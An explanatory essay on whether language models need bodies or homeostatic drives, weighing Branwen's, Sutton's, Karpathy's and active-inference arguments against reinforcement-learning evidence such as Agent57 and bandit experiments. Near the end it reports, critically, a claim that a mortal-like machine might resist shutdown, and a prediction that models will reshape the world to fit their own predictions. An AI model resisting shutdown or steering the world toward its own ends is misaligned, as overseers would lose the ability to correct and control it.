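# Do language models need a body or drives? What next-token prediction can and cannot teach

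## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from text. In the first and longest phase of training, a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of documents that people wrote. Animals learn differently. A young crow learns which shells break by dropping them on rocks, and hunger keeps it trying. A language model has no body and never gets hungry, and its usual training includes no reward for curiosity.

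Language models perform very well despite having no body or drives. Anthropic reports on its page *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model of that name can run loosely specified engineering work for days and direct hundreds of other AI agents. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in unfamiliar game-like environments. What, if anything, do language models lack by having no body and no drives? The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* (2023) that a machine can do without most drives and learns the rest implicitly.

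Alan Turing raised a version of the question in 1948. In his paper *Intelligent Machinery*, he weighed two ways to build a thinking machine, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*. One was a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands, controlled remotely by a large computer. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, but too slow and impractical, and remarked that even the robot would have no contact with food, sex or sport. The other was a "brain" more or less without a body, which he proposed to try on games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Today's language models are strong at much the same tasks. Turing also held that people learn largely from the culture of those around them. A corpus of human writing records a good part of that culture, but Brooks takes Turing to have meant live interaction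 with others, which a corpus does not offer.

### How a model learns from text

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. The sentence "The soup is too hot to eat." might become eight tokens: seven words and a full stop. A prefix is all the text up to some point, such as "The soup is too hot to".

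Given that prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "eat" 0.5, "serve" 0.1 and "purple" almost nothing. The next token in the text is "eat", so the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give "eat" slightly more probability after that prefix next time. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) explains that nobody has to label anything, because ordinary text already contains the correct next words. Training does this at every position in the sentence at once. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that at each position the model receives the true prefix from the document, even if it would have predicted something else. During this phase, it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

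*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) identifies the target of next-token prediction as the frequency with which each token follows a given context in the training corpus. If "The soup is too hot to" occurs a hundred times in the corpus and "eat" follows it sixty times, the best probability for the model to assign to "eat" is 0.6.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces next-token prediction to Andrei Markov, who modelled language as a chain of dependent symbols, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 used a look-up table of which character follows which short run of characters. A table doesn't help with long prefixes, because most of them occur once or never. To predict well after a prefix it has not seen, a model must learn regularities from other texts that also apply there.

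Some of those regularities concern more than spelling and grammar. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes how the researcher Alec Radford trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character. The model achieved state-of-the-art results at detecting whether a review was favourable, though Radford had not designed it for that. An angry review continues differently from a happy one, so information about the mood improved the predictions. This is a narrow case, and a reviewer's mood leaves plenty of traces in the wording. But it shows that training on a simple target can produce an ability that isn't part of the target, and much of the dispute over bodies and drives is about what else a model can learn this way.

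### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first phase of next-token prediction. Post-training follows it and consists of fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developers score the model's outputs and adjust the model to score higher. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives a simplified picture in which post-training shifts probability towards tokens with a higher estimated reward, while a penalty keeps the result close to the pretrained model.

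GPT-4, the model in Branwen's example, went through both phases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it first learned to predict the next token in a document and then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which builds its reward from people's judgements of sample answers. Later models have both phases too. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer, and Anthropic reports that it post-trained and fine-tuned Claude Opus 5 after pretraining.

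When a current model does something impressive, next-token prediction alone may not explain it. It does mostly explain GPT-4's exam results, since OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning. But exam questions are short texts with an answer at the end, so the finding may not apply to a week of engineering work.

### Policies, rewards, bodies and drives

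A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A cyclist who stops at nine out of ten amber lights has a policy for amber lights, even if they couldn't state it. For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. A reward is a number that scores what happened, like the points in a pinball game. Reinforcement learning changes a policy to raise the expected total reward.

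Embodiment means having a body whose senses and movements link the learner to the world in a continuous loop. Someone carrying a full cup across a room sees the liquid tilt and adjusts their hand, which changes what they see next. Sensory input alone is not embodiment. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, but it could not move to get a better view.

A homeostatic drive is a motivation that grows as some internal variable moves away from the level needed for survival. Thirst is the standard example, and its variable is the body's water. A thermostat corrects deviations in a similar way, but its own survival does not depend on the room's temperature. Intrinsic motivation, by contrast, is a built-in reward for novelty, surprise or learning progress, separate from the reward for the task. A toddler who empties a kitchen drawer without needing anything in it probably has this motivation. Engineers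 can give a machine something comparable. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), a "curiosity module" computes an extra reward at every time step, which changes the signal the agent learns from.

### Three claims about what a learner needs

People who say that an intelligent machine "needs" a body or drives may mean any of these:

- It needs a body while it learns.
- It needs drives that its designers build in.
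- It needs the behaviour that drives produce in animals, such as exploring or avoiding damage.

Different evidence bears on each claim. If a system without a body does a task as well as learners with bodies, that is evidence against the claim about bodies, at least for that task. Somebody may still have needed a body, because the people who wrote the training text had bodies and often described what they had seen and handled. The claim about built-in drives fails if a learner without them succeeds. The claim about behaviour concerns the task more than the learner, because some problems can't be solved without looking for missing information.

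Much confusion comes from assuming that a behaviour implies a matching drive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in a 2023 post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Survival is an easy example, because a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if a truck wrecks it. The robot could avoid the truck through an instinct like fear, or by working out that a collision would stop it from fetching the coffee and rejecting any plan that leads to one.

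Soares treats curiosity the same way. Humans value it for its own sake, evolution gave it to us as a drive, and it consists of useful behavior: noticing a surprise and focusing on it until it is explained. A capable machine probably needs that behavior, but that doesn't mean it must have the drive, let alone value curiosity for its own sake.

That is an argument about what is possible, and Rentschler and Roberts (2025) built an example in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. Their agent played a slot machine with three arms, each paying out with an unknown probability that stayed fixed for 30 episodes on average and then changed. The agent received reward only for payouts, with no bonus for trying an untested arm. Yet a player who settles on the first arm that pays will often miss a better one, so a good score requires some exploration.

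The agent was a small pretrained language model, Llama 3.2, with extra trainable parts, and it read a running record of its past actions and rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0 and always playing the best arm scores 1, it scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by design, scored 0.61. In this setting, the behaviour claim held because exploration was useful, but the built-in-drive claim did not, because the agent explored without a bonus for novelty.

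Rentschler and Roberts conclude that such exploration depends on a repeating environment and enough memory to use the repetition. When the reward probabilities changed after every episode, the agent's score fell to 0.04, and with a memory of only 32 tokens it fell to −0.05. These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the score would fall however much the agent explored. Exploring gains the agent nothing if the arms change every time or if it cannot remember their rewards.

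Training that counted only the current episode's reward gave agents no incentive to gather information for later, but they still explored on the slot machine. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the model's estimates vary in a way that resembles random sampling, which would make this exploration something of an accident. In a small maze, where finding the goal takes many steps, the incentive did matter. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when training gave weight to later episodes, but even then some agents never found the goal and some wasted time walking into walls.

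The agents needed varied data to learn from, and the experimenters supplied it without a drive by recording uniformly random actions beforehand. A commenter under Soares's post raised a related objection. The commenter granted that a superintelligent system could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked how it would become superintelligent in the first place. Developers will probably want a curiosity drive, the commenter argued, because it adds to the reward signal during learning and lets a system improve through free self-play. That is a good reason to build in a drive when rewards are rare and nobody has collected good data, but it doesn't show that developers must.

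Designers also don't have to write the drive themselves. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, an outer search tries out many small programs as curiosity modules and keeps those that help an agent collect more reward over its lifetime. The method is based on the idea that evolution found curiosity in a similar way, as a mechanism for getting young animals to explore. A machine could therefore end up with a real curiosity drive that no engineer specified.

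### Needed for what?

Whether a language model needs a body or drives also depends on the standard it has to meet. A model that correctly advises a hiker about dehydration can use the word "thirst" competently. Many philosophers would say that understanding the word also requires grounding, a connection between the word and the thing in the world it stands for. A third standard is having a point of view, so that something could matter to the model in the way that water matters to someone who is thirsty. A model might need a body to have a point of view but not to give good advice. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether language models need bodies, because they have different standards in mind.

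The main question here is competence, which is the easiest of these to test. A body or a drive is "needed" in the strict sense if a system cannot do a task without it, and in a looser sense if the system can do the task without it but only with far more data and practice than an animal would use. The looser sense matters in practice because data can run out and trials with a physical robot are slow.

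There are six capacities that training on existing text might fail to supply:

- acting reliably over many steps, when each step starts from the results of the model's own earlier choices
- perceptual knowledge, such as which of two colours is closer to a third
- motor control, for instance of a robot's hand
- exploration, meaning the search for information that the training text does not contain
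- continued learning after training ends, which OpenAI listed among the things GPT-4 could not do
- motivation, in the sense of aims that persist from one situation to the next.

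## Why might an AI need no built-in body or drives?

Nate Soares distinguished curious behaviour from a curiosity drive and from valuing curiosity for its own sake. Soares had in mind the argument, made by some people, that a curious AI would keep humanity around because humans are interesting. That would require the AI to care about curiosity itself, which skill at hard tasks doesn't guarantee. Soares didn't rule out that an AI might develop something like a human drive anyway.

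In a comment under the post, Gwern Branwen suggested how the behaviour could arise without a drive, and later turned the comment into a separate page, *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Branwen thinks training produces curious behaviour wherever that behaviour earns reward, and that animals need several of their drives only because of biological limits that machines don't share.

### Abilities as by-products of reward

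*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues, proposes that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich environment will pick up perception, memory, planning and language without a separate goal for each, because it needs them to get the reward. Its example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead rivals about their location.

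Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although it got no direct reward for either. Go is a much simpler environment than a squirrel's, and they present their general claim as a conjecture, with no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

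Branwen adds the converse, that an agent doesn't develop abilities that don't help it earn reward. An agent that can master its environment without exploring will not learn to explore. It will not learn caution if surviving earns it no more reward later in the episode. If the environment hardly changes, the agent needs no memory, because training can store the right responses in its weights.

The squirrel is a poor example for arguing that an AI needs no drives, because its reward is a homeostatic drive. Silver and colleagues argue that one reward can replace many special-purpose goals, but this doesn't show that an agent needs no built-in motivation. They also allow that the reward an agent learns from may differ from its designer's goal, so an agent could have a built-in reward for curiosity.

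### The kitten and the catbot

Branwen's main example is play. A kitten pounces on imaginary prey and trips over its own paws. An adult cat that hunted this badly would starve, so the kitten has to practise early. Each generation has to learn again because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into a kitten, and the cat genome can't hold everything an adult cat has learned.

A robot cat, or "catbot", would not have this problem. Its skills are in the weights of a neural network, which a manufacturer can copy into each new body. No two bodies are exactly alike, so the network has to adjust to differences such as a stiff leg or a weak motor. Branwen expects this to take seconds or minutes if engineers have trained the network in simulations that vary the body and surroundings a little each time. This training makes the network learn to adapt within each trial, and a real body is one more variation.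 If that failed, engineers could pool the catbots' recorded experience and train the network on all of it.

The ability to copy a trained network is a good reason to think machines don't need to play in every generation. Some network still has to learn to pounce before anyone can copy it, and a simulated robot cat practicing over thousands of trials is doing much the same thing as a kitten at play. But this practice only has to happen once. The robot also needs no urge to practice, because people schedule its training, whereas a kitten needs the urge because nobody does this for it.

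Branwen treats dreaming in the same way. A robot could get the possible benefits of sleep without shutting down for eight hours a night. If dreams make an animal's model of the world more robust, a server can run that process while the robot works. If dreams rehearse movements, a single period of training can provide that practice for every copy. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed that sleep scales back connections that grew stronger during the day, but engineers can stop a network's weights from growing with a simple mathematical correction.

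### When curiosity pays

Branwen argues that curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. The environment must contain surprises that neither evolution nor earlier training could have prepared the agent for, but it can't be so chaotic that discoveries quickly become useless. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, which is why plants are never curious. It must also remember what it learns and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the time and effort spent learning.

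Rentschler and Roberts's slot-machine experiments are only loosely consistent with this explanation, because a low score doesn't show that an agent has stopped exploring. Even Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.07 when the payouts changed after every episode. How much memory an agent needs depends on the task. Cutting it from 1,024 tokens to 256 didn't hurt performance on the slot machine, but in the maze, where an episode takes more steps, the score dropped from 0.67 to 0.12.

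A bigger problem for Branwen is that an agent can fail to learn curiosity even when curiosity would increase its reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built a slot machine whose first arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. Over many pulls, the best plan is to give up some of that sure reward, try the other arms and stay with the best. Early in training, though, an agent hasn't learned to go back to a great arm after finding it, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns to keep pulling the first arm. It then stops finding better arms, so it has no chance to learn to go back to them.

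An established method called RL² fell into this trap and collected an average total reward of 56, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling. Norman and Clune's method, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, reached 128. It reinforces the explorer's behaviour when the exploiter does better afterwards. Rentschler and Roberts's agent may have escaped the trap because it learned from a record of random actions, so it could not stop gathering information partway through training.

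These results support the commenter under Soares's post who asked how a machine would get good enough to plan its way to curious behaviour. They give less support to the commenter's proposed remedy, a curiosity drive. Norman and Clune tested HyperX, a method that rewards visits to new states but gradually removes that reward during training, on two navigation tasks with the same trap. HyperX scored −0.2 and 0.07, while their own method scored 2.0 and 0.47. The explorer in their method learns from the exploiter's later success and gets no reward for novelty itself.

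Even where somebody has to explore, Branwen argues, the individual machine may not have to be curious. Branwen lists five substitutes:

- Existing data may be enough. People have recorded so much of what they do, including idiotic stunts on video, that a network can learn from their mistakes.
- A network can do its exploring in simulation, as the catbot does.
- In a large fleet of robots, some will run into rare situations by chance, and all of them can learn from the records.
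- Simple randomness often works. An "epsilon-greedy" agent usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally takes a random one.
- Each robot in a population can commit itself to a different hypothesis about the world and act on it until it succeeds or breaks. The shared model then learns from the outcome.

Each committed robot is single-minded rather than curious, yet the population as a whole explores well. Somebody still has to design that arrangement, so it replaces the drive with another built-in mechanism, as does epsilon-greedy randomness. Of these substitutes, only existing data lets the learner skip trial and error altogether, and it is the one that applies to GPT-4.

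### The claim about GPT-4

Branwen argues that systems like GPT-4 unsurprisingly do well even though their architecture doesn't explicitly include embodiment or homeostatic drives. In this view, most of these things are unnecessary, and a machine learns the necessary ones better implicitly, by optimising a reward. Branwen counts next-token prediction as such a reward, reasoning that it is behaviour cloning and therefore offline reinforcement learning.

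Branwen gives reasons for only part of this. Branwen argues in some detail against play, sleep and individual curiosity, but says almost nothing about hunger, thirst and pain beyond remarking that a catbot has no use for oxygen, litter boxes or taurine. The claim that "most" drives are unnecessary generalises from a few examples, and no comparison supports the word "better". Branwen also asserts without argument that next-token prediction is offline reinforcement learning. That step matters a lot because the catbot learned by trying things and getting rewards, while GPT-4 tried nothing during pretraining.

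GPT-4's network has no component for hunger or curiosity, but we can't infer from its architecture alone what it learned from its training text.

### Did Agent57 go nowhere?

The later version of Branwen's argument adds that architectures that do try to provide for such things, "like Agent57, seem to never go anywhere". Agent57 is a game-playing agent from the AI company DeepMind. It has no body and nothing like hunger, but it does have a built-in reward for novelty, so it tests only the part of the argument about curiosity.

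Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, tried to build an agent that would beat a human benchmark score on all 57 games in a standard Atari 2600 collection. The best earlier agents had done so on 51 or 52 games and often learned nothing on the rest. In some games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, and until then an agent that learns only from the game's rewards has nothing to learn from.

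Agent57 therefore learns from a combined reward:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when the agent sees something unlike what it has seen earlier in the episode, and up to five times higher if it has rarely seen anything like it in all its training. The agent learns 32 policies with different values of β and different planning horizons, and a controller more often selects those that score best in the current game. Agent57 was the first to beat the benchmark on all 57 games, though it needed 78 billion frames of play.

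A comparison in the same paper roughly shows what the novelty reward contributed. A version of an older agent, R2D2, had a similar controller but no novelty reward, and explored through random actions. This version beat the benchmark on 54 games and had higher mean and median scores than Agent57, so simple randomness was enough for most games, as Branwen would expect. On the other three, the published averages imply that it got less than halfway from random play to the human score.

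Curiosity doesn't explain success on every hard game. The last game Agent57 mastered was *Skiing*, where the reward comes only at the end of the run. Plain R2D2 beat the human score there once experimenters gave more weight to distant rewards. A novelty reward can also hurt performance. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a test room in which touching a coin earned a point and ended the episode, so a strongly exploratory policy did best by avoiding the coin and wandering the rest of the room. Agent57's predecessor, which had the novelty reward but no controller, beat the benchmark on only 51 games.

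Later agents kept the novelty reward. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) modified Agent57 without removing that reward, and their agent beat the benchmark on all 57 games with 390 million frames, a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed. MuZero, a very strong agent without a novelty reward, had beaten the benchmark on only 51 games after 20 billion frames. Research on intrinsic rewards has also continued, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) reports better results on Atari from combining several of them than from using one. Branwen's remark is therefore wrong about Atari. However, *Minding Motivation* (2025) points out that researchers mostly measure scores and know little about how intrinsic motivation changes the way agents behave.

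The remark is easier to defend as a statement about general-purpose AI. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the early OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the field's years of training agents on games a misstep. Karpathy's own project at the time tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but agents that were mashing keys earned rewards too rarely to learn anything. Karpathy said such agents work now because engineers build them on top of a language model. Besides adding a curiosity drive, engineers can therefore address rare rewards by starting with an agent that already knows enough to succeed occasionally.

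### A starting point made of human documents

Karpathy developed this idea in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a reply to Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. Karpathy reports that Sutton wants machines to learn from their own experience, partly through built-in motives such as fun and curiosity, and that he thinks pretraining on human text is the wrong way to begin. So Sutton shares Branwen's premise about reward but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about language models.

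Karpathy replies that animals don't begin from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn that so quickly by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. (This is also a reason for caution about the kitten example, since a genome can evidently hold a good deal of motor skill.) Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they have a vast number of documents, and a network that learns to imitate them also starts with a lot in place. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and its products ghosts rather than animals.

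Patel objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide a way of learning, while pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the objection had force, but answered that pretraining provides both. Besides facts, the network learns general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Karpathy suspects that models would do better in unfamiliar situations if they remembered fewer facts.

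Evolution and language model training select for different things. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists homeostasis, self-preservation, curiosity and play among the pressures that shaped animals. Training shapes language models mainly to imitate human text, and after that to earn task rewards and please users.

If this account is right, GPT-4 is weak evidence that intelligence can arise without drives, because people with bodies and drives wrote its training text. Someone hungry found out which mushrooms are safe, someone bothered by a noise took an engine apart, and both wrote down what they learned. A model trained on their reports may have much of what drives like hunger and curiosity produce without having those drives. Branwen suggests something similar, that humans explore so much that a network may not need to.

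That record also limits what a model can learn, and *Reward is enough* gives Branwen less support here than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues doubt that language modelling alone can produce the full range of linguistic abilities, and they expect learning from a fixed data set to suffice only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. For example, they think a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. The strongest current models are not a clean test of these claims, because their developers also trained them with rewards.

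## Why do some researchers think a mind needs a body and needs of its own?

Researchers who think a mind needs a body often start with hunger, thirst and pain, which Branwen's argument hardly covers.

Some of these researchers' arguments concern competence, so a good enough system without a body or needs could prove them wrong. Others concern meaning, that is, whether a system understands its own words or has goals of its own, and no test score can settle those. Many authors make both kinds of argument at once, so it helps to ask what a system would fail to do if each argument were right.

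### How a need becomes a reward

In most reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward. Nobody does this for an animal, and water is worth much more to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for this. They start from internal variables such as body temperature and blood glucose, each with a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive is a function of the distance between the animal's internal state and its set points. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

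reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for water is 10, the animal's level is 6, and the drive is the squared distance between them. The drive is then 4², or 16. A drink that adds 3 units brings the level to 9 and the drive to 1, so the reward is 15. A second drink of the same size takes the level to 12, past the set point, so the drive rises to 4 and the reward is −3.

The drive gives the animal a reason to stop drinking, which it would never have with a fixed reward of, say, 5 points per drink. The animal's priorities also change with its state. If its water level had been 2 instead of 6, the first drink would have earned 39 points instead of 15, so a very thirsty animal has more reason to leave its food and look for water. The drive also gives it a reason to stay away from fatal states, which lie far from the set point. The animal loses 9 points when its water level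 falls from 6 to 5, and 17 when it falls from 2 to 1.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a learner that maximises this reward also keeps its internal state as close to the set points as it can over time. The proof requires the learner to discount, meaning that it gives less weight to rewards the later they come. The water example shows why. One route from 6 to the set point goes through 9 and earns 15 and then 1. Another goes through 0 and earns −84 and then 100. Both add up to 16, although the second might kill the animal. If a delay of one step multiplies a reward by 0.9, the first route is worth 15.9 and the second only 6. Over an unlimited number of steps, the general rule is:

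total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

Here γ is the weight for a delay of one step, 0.9 in the example. The learner can't change its starting drive, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. If γ is 1, the last term disappears and the learner has no reason to prefer the safe route.

Because the learner takes later drives into account, it can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-based reward learned the same response. The theory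 also predicts that animals can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. A rival theory allows only reflexes such as shivering, so experiments could test which theory is right.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the work that followed. In simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states, because they had to get to their food. An agent may also accept a worse state for a while, much as a fever raises the body's temperature but helps to clear an infection. Curiosity remains useful to an agent with needs. An agent that has found water must still look for food, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a curiosity reward to help it search.

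They also point out that such an agent doesn't rely on a reward system outside its body. That is true once the agent is running, but somebody first has to choose the set points and the shape of the drive, which in animals came from evolution. The "body" can also be just a number in a program, labeled "water", that starts at 6 and falls by 1 every minute. The theory is therefore a better argument for built-in drives than for physical bodies.

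This view predicts an observable failure. A robot with a fixed reward for charging its battery should charge too often, and at the wrong times, unless its designers write in the exceptions by hand. The view predicts nothing specific about a language model that answers questions, because the model has no internal variable that it must keep within limits.

### Machines with something at stake

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors and having them regulate their own condition, as living things do through homeostasis. Such a robot would have something at stake in what it did. They did not claim to have built a machine with feelings.

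Damasio also contributed to a more ambitious argument. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, take two conditions of embodiment from the philosopher Martin Heidegger and restate them in the language of reinforcement learning:

- "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so events there can change its sensors, its limbs and even its policy. A chess program doesn't meet this condition, because no move on the board can blur its view of the pieces.
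- "Being-towards-death" means that there are states from which the agent can never act again, and that it drifts towards them unless it makes an effort not to. A video-game character that dies and restarts the level is not mortal in this sense.

Christov-Moore and colleagues reason that an agent in this position has to keep itself going, and that the best way to do this over a long period is to keep its options open. They measure this by "empowerment", which is roughly how much the agent's actions can influence the variety of future states. A dead agent has none, since whatever it does leads to the same state. To keep its options open in a changing world, the agent has to learn what causes what, including how its own sensors and limbs might fail. This causal knowledge should carry over to new situations better than habits tied to one task. Other agents can also widen or narrow its options,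 so it has a reason to help them stay capable. They think care for others could grow out of this.

They cite other people's simulations but offer no proof or simulation of their own. In one of the cited simulations, agents that tried to keep their future paths as varied as possible went straight to food when their energy was low and behaved more variably otherwise, without any reward for surviving. This supports the claim that mortality leads to sensible behaviour.

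The evidence on care supports their view less well. In another experiment, two agents each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help, and they began to help only when their own drive included the partner's distance from its set point. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for the idea that care comes from extending the self to include others. But shared vulnerability was not enough to produce care, because concern for the partner already had to be part of the drive.

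If the claim about generalisation is right, an agent that can suffer damage should cope better with unfamiliar conditions than a similar agent that can't. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest testing this in simulation, for example with a damage counter that makes the agent's sensors less precise, or with motors that weaken over time. If that is a fair test, the body doesn't have to be physical, despite the paper's title. They also say that current AI systems are brittle in open-ended settings, but this is weak evidence for their explanation, because a lack of suitable training data could also make the systems brittle.

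Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with something to lose, and so a motive to persist, might resist being shut down. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but they give little argument for this.

### Why active inference makes language models look passive

Active inference starts from prediction instead of reward. On this theory, an organism has an internal model that predicts what it will sense, and it tries to keep its prediction errors small by changing either the model or the world. Someone who expects a quiet street and hears a siren revises their expectation. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cold person, whose temperature should be about 37 °C. They can instead act, and might shiver or ask for a blanket, depending on who is with them. The action changes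 what the person senses next, which leads to new predictions and new actions in a loop of perception and action.

In this account, homeostatic needs are predictions that the organism can't easily give up. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* treats set points such as temperature and blood glucose as "beliefs" about the states an organism must occupy to survive. Keramati and Gutkin note a connection with their own theory, in which the drive can be read as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in its current state. A thirsty organism is then in an improbable state. If the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 10, the surprise is the squared distance used in the water example, apart from a constant and a choice of scale.

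Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston and colleagues argued in *Generating meaning* (2024) that language models don't fit the theory well, even though they also learn by reducing prediction errors. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston restate the case in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025). They call the training of language models passive because the model can't choose what to read or ignore, has no goals of its own and can't test a guess by doing something. An infant can test a guess about a cup by pushing it off the table. Organisms also learn what is good or bad for them by sensing the state of their own bodies, and nothing in a training corpus is good or bad for the model in this way.

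The point about testing guesses concerns competence, and some evidence from infants supports it. Di Paolo and colleagues describe experiments with three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp objects properly and don't understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys with Velcro mittens, the infants recognised the same actions when an experimenter performed them. Acting clearly helped, but three-month-olds can't read, so we can't conclude from this result whether a learner with a huge library could get the same understanding without acting.

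Pezzulo and colleagues raise two testable possibilities. A system that learns only from human-generated data may be unable to go beyond what people know and have expressed. A system trained away from the real world may cope badly with the world's noise and ambiguity, so that people end up simplifying their homes and roads to suit the machines. They also allow that a large and varied enough data set might make agency unnecessary.

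The ceiling is hard to test because it applies to systems that learn only from human data. The leading models also learn from rewards, so an original discovery by one of them wouldn't refute the prediction. AlphaZero discovered new openings in Go without having a body, which is some evidence that a system that learns from its own actions can discover things that aren't in the human record. Pezzulo and colleagues also describe a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. Their best argument about competence is therefore an argument for interaction, which a system can have without a body.

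### Have tool-using agents closed the loop?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that a language model's passivity is a matter of degree. They compare training to perception and the model's outputs to actions. These outputs affect the world when they appear on web pages, when people carry out the plans they contain, and when other software uses them as input. The researchers argue that the model mostly lacks a way to perceive these effects. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and the training data reflected few of the previous generation's effects.

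Kulveit and colleagues also use the theory to explain why language models state falsehoods as fact. A learner that sensed only other people's conversations, and switched to a different year and different speakers every few minutes, would have no fixed standpoint from which to tell what is real. If it heard that a woman had drawn her sword and was threatening heretics, this could be history, a fantasy novel or somebody playing a video game, and the learner would have to keep all three possibilities open to predict the next words. The researchers therefore suggest presenting training documents in a more systematic order, with more stable context. Developers could test this by counting the model's false statements.

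They expected the feedback loop between a model's outputs and its training to close in three ways, each tighter than the last. A model's outputs could end up in the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or the model could update continuously as people responded to it. They considered web search and reinforcement learning from human feedback only minimal versions of this loop, because the results of what a model does after release still don't reach its training.

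Tool use has since closed part of the loop between action and perception. A coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the mistake, so it perceives the results of its actions. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the additions that turn a language model into such an agent, including external memory, planning, tools and procedures for checking its own work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can work on engineering tasks for days, which suggests that agents can now repeat this loop quickly and for a long time within a task.

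Tool use doesn't close the slower loop, in which the results change the model's weights. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on the results of its tool use, but unless they keep doing so after release, what the agent learns after that lasts only as long as its notes.

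Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter loop will make models more self-aware. In their analogy, someone watching dozens of security camera feeds can find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. They also expect models to learn to change the world to fit the models' own predictions.

The second prediction is doubtful for ordinary pretraining. The text is fixed before the model sees it, so training can't reward the model for making the text easier to predict. The effect would have to build up over many rounds of training, with each model influencing the text that the next one learns from. A language model also has nothing like the 37 °C temperature that a human body maintains. When the text differs from the model's prediction, training changes the prediction, but an organism that only changed its prediction as its temperature fell would die.

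### Relevance and agency

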